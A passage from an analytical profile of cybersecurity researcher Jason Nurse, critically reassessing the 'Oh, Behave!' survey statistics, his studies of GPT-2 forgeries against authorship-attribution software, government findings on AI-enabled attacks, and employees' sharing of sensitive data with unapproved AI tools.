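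However, the Kent repository names only the university as the paper's funder. Nurse and colleagues also reported the view, unfavourable to CybSafe, that human risk management is a rebranding. This suggests that they didn't simply write to suit the company, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a trial by researchers with no commercial interest.

### The "Oh, Behave!" surveys

CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, have surveyed the public every year since 2021 for a report called *Oh, Behave!* They ask people what they think and do about online security. Suzie Dobrontei, a social psychologist at CybSafe, is the lead author, and Nurse is a co-author. The 2025-2026 edition covered more than 6,500 people in seven countries. The 2026-2027 edition covered 5,000 adults in the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Singapore, according to the National Cybersecurity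 Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026).

In the latest edition, 81 per cent of American respondents called staying secure online a priority and 58 per cent worried about becoming victims of cybercrime. Yet Dobrontei found that 21 per cent of respondents know how to use MFA but have never used it or have given it up. The figure was the same for strong passwords and 20 per cent for installing updates. These people already have the knowledge, so another lesson is unlikely to help them. The figures alone do not show whether they lack opportunity or motivation, the other two components of COM-B.

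Only 47 per cent of employed respondents had to take any security training. The Alliance announced that training works, citing the 88 per cent of trained respondents who found it useful, the 54 per cent who said they had become better at spotting phishing and the 49 per cent who said they had set up MFA. These figures are self-reported. Ho and colleagues counted clicks instead and found a benefit of 1.7 percentage points.

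Nurse has used the survey to show security professionals how much their training preferences differ from other people's. At the Infosecurity Europe conference in 2025, he asked the audience which kind of training they preferred, and they overwhelmingly chose games. Only 11 per cent of survey respondents chose games, and most preferred video or written material. Computer Weekly reported that he then asked whether users are right about what works for them.

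In the San Diego trial, Ho and colleagues found that employees completed static training pages more often than interactive exercises, but only those who completed the interactive exercises were less likely to click on phishing links later. This difference may reflect the sort of person who finishes an exercise rather than the effect of the training.

In February 2026 CybSafe and the Alliance published Dobrontei's *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025* (2026), which draws on more than 25,000 responses. Over the five years, people became more aware of security but reported less secure behaviour.

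| Share of respondents who | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of MFA | 52% (2021) | 77% |
| Used MFA regularly | 94% (2022) | 53% |
| Always installed software updates | 44% (2021) | 31% |
| Saw cost as a major barrier to security | 43% (2021) | 53% |
| Thought losing money online was unavoidable | 25% (2022) | 31% |
| Thought their data was "already out there" | 22% (2023) | 34% |

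In the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybercrime Victimization Climbs to Record High 44% Over Five-Year Period* (2026), Alashe attributed the decline to time pressure, complexity and fatigue, not carelessness. This agrees with what Nurse and his co-authors argued in 2015, but the trend is uncertain. The countries surveyed changed between editions, so part of any rise or fall may come from asking different populations. People may also misremember their habits or describe them too favourably.

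The fall in MFA use, the most dramatic result, may reflect a change in which respondents were counted. The 94 per cent can hardly be a share of everyone in the 2022 survey, because only 52 per cent had heard of MFA the year before. It is more likely a share of those who already knew about MFA or had turned it on. That share can fall as less enthusiastic people learn about MFA, even if nobody stops using it. To find out whether people are giving up on security, researchers would need to follow the same group over several years, and preferably check their settings as well as asking about them.

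## AI-enabled threats and the use of AI at work

Nurse was studying AI as a means of deception before the "Oh, Behave!" surveys began asking about it in 2024. His work on AI is mainly about the dangers of criminals using it to attack people and of employees giving it confidential data.

### Machine-written text

In *The Anatomy of Online Deception*, Everett, Nurse and Erola (2016) studied how easily a bot, a program that posts automatically, could pass for a person on social media. Posts there are short, informal and full of inconsistencies, so a bot's mistakes are less conspicuous. They trained a set of models to generate text, then studied whether people would believe a human had written it and what made some samples more convincing than others. The paper appeared while Nurse was still at Oxford, three years before OpenAI released GPT-2. Language models now write much better, so the results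 don't show how often a bot would fool people today.

His next study of machine-written text, *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?* (Jones, Nurse and Li, 2022), tested whether GPT-2 could imitate a person's writing well enough to fool authorship attribution programs. These programs compare an anonymous text with the known writing of several people and pick the most likely author. Researchers have proposed using them in forensic investigations and to detect phishing emails and hijacked accounts.

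The three Kent researchers chose 100 bloggers and 100 Twitter users at random and took 300 posts by each. For each person, they gave GPT-2 extra training on between 50 and 250 of that person's posts and had it write 100 new texts in the same style. They threw out copies and anything shorter than five words. They also trained several attribution programs on genuine posts by five authors at a time, then tested these programs on the fakes. An imitation succeeded if the program attributed it to the person GPT-2 was imitating.

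Jones and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, on which 1 is perfect. On genuine posts, the best program scored 0.86 for blogs and 0.80 for tweets. On fake blog posts, the two strongest programs scored above 0.8, so they usually named the imitated blogger. A third program scored 0.75 on genuine blog posts but only about 0.4 on the fakes, so some methods are harder to fool. Training GPT-2 on 50 posts worked about as well as training it on 250. Fake tweets were less convincing than fake blog posts, perhaps because tweets give the model less to learn from.

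The results hardly changed when Jones and colleagues retrained the simpler programs on features of style alone, such as average sentence length, to check whether the programs had simply recognised each blogger's favourite subjects.

A more serious problem was that GPT-2 and the attribution programs had learned from many of the same posts. When the team trained the programs on other posts by the same people, the highest scores on the fakes fell to 0.77 for blogs and 0.71 for tweets. Jones and colleagues therefore suggested that developers keep a private collection of each author's writing, which a forger could not copy. They accepted that this would be difficult for investigators who have only public posts.

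The test also made forgery easier, because each program had to choose one of five people and could not answer "someone else" or "a machine". A fake based on one blogger's posts only had to resemble that blogger more than the other four people. The study is therefore good evidence that attribution software cannot expose a forgery by itself, but weaker evidence that the forgeries closely resembled the real writing. Jones and colleagues noted that separate detectors could still identify machine-written text, though usually only from the model and platform they had been trained on. The researchers did not test whether the fakes would fool human readers.

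Between these two studies, Nurse worked on what people tell chatbots. The Kent Academic Repository lists three papers from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He and Rahime Belen Sağlam wrote about whether chatbots comply with European data protection law, and with Duncan Hodges they examined users' privacy concerns. The third paper, led by Oliver Buckley, was about using chatbots to improve the disclosure of sensitive information. The repository also lists work on using AI for defence, such as a 2020 paper with Lukas Halgas and Ioannis Agrafiotis on detecting phishing with neural networks.

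### "The most significant unsolved problem"

When Dallaway asked Nurse in 2024 what the biggest unsolved problem in cyber security was, Nurse named the advance of AI. He said, without giving examples, that AI keeps "moving the goalposts" for anyone trying to protect themselves or their business, that defenders are always catching up, and that AI-powered attacks are harder to detect and prevent.

However, in September his employer, CybSafe (2024), announced that traditional risks such as phishing and ransomware were still the biggest issues facing businesses, although AI was making them harder to spot. Its chief executive, Oz Alashe, said the fundamental threats had not changed. The two positions are compatible if AI is mainly improving old kinds of attack.

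Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this has largely happened, though attackers have also begun to automate whole stages of their work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed the literature and consulted experts from government, industry and universities. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), it found that AI had magnified the reach and impact of traditional attacks. Criminals can produce better phishing messages and deepfakes (fabricated video, images or sound), and attack faster, more accurately and on a larger scale.

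GAO described two recent cases from industry reports. In one, in February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen login details. The attacker got into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. AI made the attacker more capable, but the weaknesses were old, and precautions Nurse has long recommended would probably have prevented much of the damage.

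The second case, from June 2026, is closer to what he said about detection. Attackers built a laboratory that used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human input. The agents searched published security research for new techniques, tried malicious code against different security products and reported which techniques worked. Strong passwords are little help against malware that attackers have already tested against the victim's security software.

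Defenders benefit from AI too. According to GAO, they use it to analyse network traffic, find weaknesses in source code and sort through large amounts of information quickly. GAO also found that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so it is hard to establish which side is gaining more. The evidence supports Nurse's description of the problem, but whether it is the biggest one is a matter of judgement.

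Many practitioners share his concern. For its *2026-2027 security awareness predictions* (2026), CybSafe surveyed 500 people who work in security and related fields. About 47 per cent expected AI to increase human cyber risk, 14 per cent expected AI to reduce it, and 28 per cent thought it too early to say. These are opinions, and CybSafe recruited respondents with help from the community around its own database of security behaviours.

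In his later interview with the University of Kent, Nurse told students that AI was creating opportunities that had not existed a few years earlier, and urged them to understand it and help shape it. He did not discuss autonomous AI agents, the regulation of the most advanced models or the possible loss of human control over them in either interview, so the interviews do not show his views on those subjects.

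### What people told the surveys about AI

Nurse's two sets of figures on AI at work come from the "Oh, Behave!" surveys, reported in CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2024-25* (2024) and *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025). The National Cybersecurity Alliance has published the main results for 2026.

| Finding | Percentage of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
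|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | All respondents | 44% | 65% | 80% |
| Have had no training on AI's security and privacy risks | AI users | 55% | 58% | 56% |
| Have shared sensitive work information with AI without their employer's knowledge | People who use AI at work | 38% | 43% | 32% |

The publishers have sometimes misreported these figures. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's press release *STUDY* (2025) put the growth in AI use between 2024 and 2025 at 21 per cent. Use actually rose by 21 percentage points, an increase of almost half. The 2025 report called the result a complete reversal, claiming that 65 per cent of people had not used AI in 2024, but the correct figure was 56 per cent.

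Part of the rise reflects a change in the countries surveyed. In 2025, Brazil and Mexico, where about three-quarters of respondents used AI, replaced Canada and New Zealand. If each of the seven countries supplied about 1,000 of the 7,000 respondents, the 2025 figure would have been about 61 per cent without Brazil and Mexico, so their inclusion added only about four points. Removing Canada and New Zealand may also have had an effect.

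In the 2025 report, 43 per cent of the 2,521 people who used AI at work had shared sensitive information. But CybSafe attributed this figure to "workers" in the executive summary and rounded it up to half of employees in the introduction. The survey went on to ask 1,074 people, about 15 per cent of all respondents, what they had shared. Half of them had shared internal company documents, 44 per cent customer or client data, 42 per cent financial data and 34 per cent software code or similar technical information.

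By 2026 the proportion had fallen to 32 per cent. The countries surveyed had changed again, as Singapore joined and Germany, Australia and Mexico left, but this probably doesn't explain the whole fall. In 2025 the rates in the four countries that stayed were 55 per cent in India, 53 in the United States, 37 in Britain and 26 in Brazil. If those rates had held and all five countries had counted equally, the 2026 figure would have been 34 per cent even if nobody in Singapore had shared anything. People may have become more careful, or less willing to admit to sharing such data. The number of people doing so may not have fallen as much as the percentage, because more people now use AI.

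The share of respondents who felt highly confident that they could recognise AI-generated content also rose, from 36 per cent in 2024 to 48 per cent in 2025, but the survey did not test whether they could. Even so, 67 per cent expected AI to make it difficult to tell real information from fake. About a third said they had received a deepfake scam call, but people can report only the calls they recognised or suspected, so this figure probably misses the most convincing ones.

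### Shadow AI

In its 2025 report, CybSafe uses these results to warn of shadow AI, employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved or does not know about. Employees may prefer a tool they already know, or want to avoid a slow approval process. Many of these tools train on what people type into them, so confidential information could leak.

The survey question was whether people had shared sensitive information without their employer's knowledge, not whether the employer had approved the tool, so it did not measure shadow AI directly. It could count someone who pasted a customer list into an approved chatbot and would miss someone who used an unapproved one to polish a harmless email. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what was sensitive.

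Dobrontei and Nurse advise employers not to ban AI, because employees already use it so widely. They recommend clear policies, secure tools and effective training instead. An employee who wants a long contract summarised would then know whether she may use AI for it and have a safe tool to use, whereas a ban would leave her just as tempted to use AI. They also pass on other researchers' suggestions that employers keep a register of AI tools, design training for particular jobs and carry out internal audits. Nurse also took part in CybSafe's *Bots Gone Wild*, a webinar on shadow AI and on how to include AI in security awareness programmes.

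This advice follows from his view that employers should make the secure choice easy. The 2026 results give some support to the call for clear policies, since 43 per cent said their employer had not clearly explained what they could share. But the surveys do not show whether any of the measures reduces leaks.

The case for training is particularly uncertain. The 2025 report attributes shadow AI partly to a lack of training, but its comparison of countries does not fit that explanation. India had the highest proportion of AI users with training, 54 per cent, and also the highest rate of sharing sensitive information. Brazil and Mexico had the least training, 31 per cent each, and the lowest rates of sharing. This pattern doesn't show that training makes people careless, because Indian respondents used AI more at work and so had more chances to share something, and employers may offer training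 because they have already noticed a problem. Still, it is a reason to test AI training before relying on it, as researchers have done with phishing training.

Security teams may also lack the power to act on the advice. In CybSafe's 2026 survey of practitioners, two-thirds said IT departments or senior leaders were driving AI adoption, and only 15.6 per cent said security staff had the authority to restrict AI tools.
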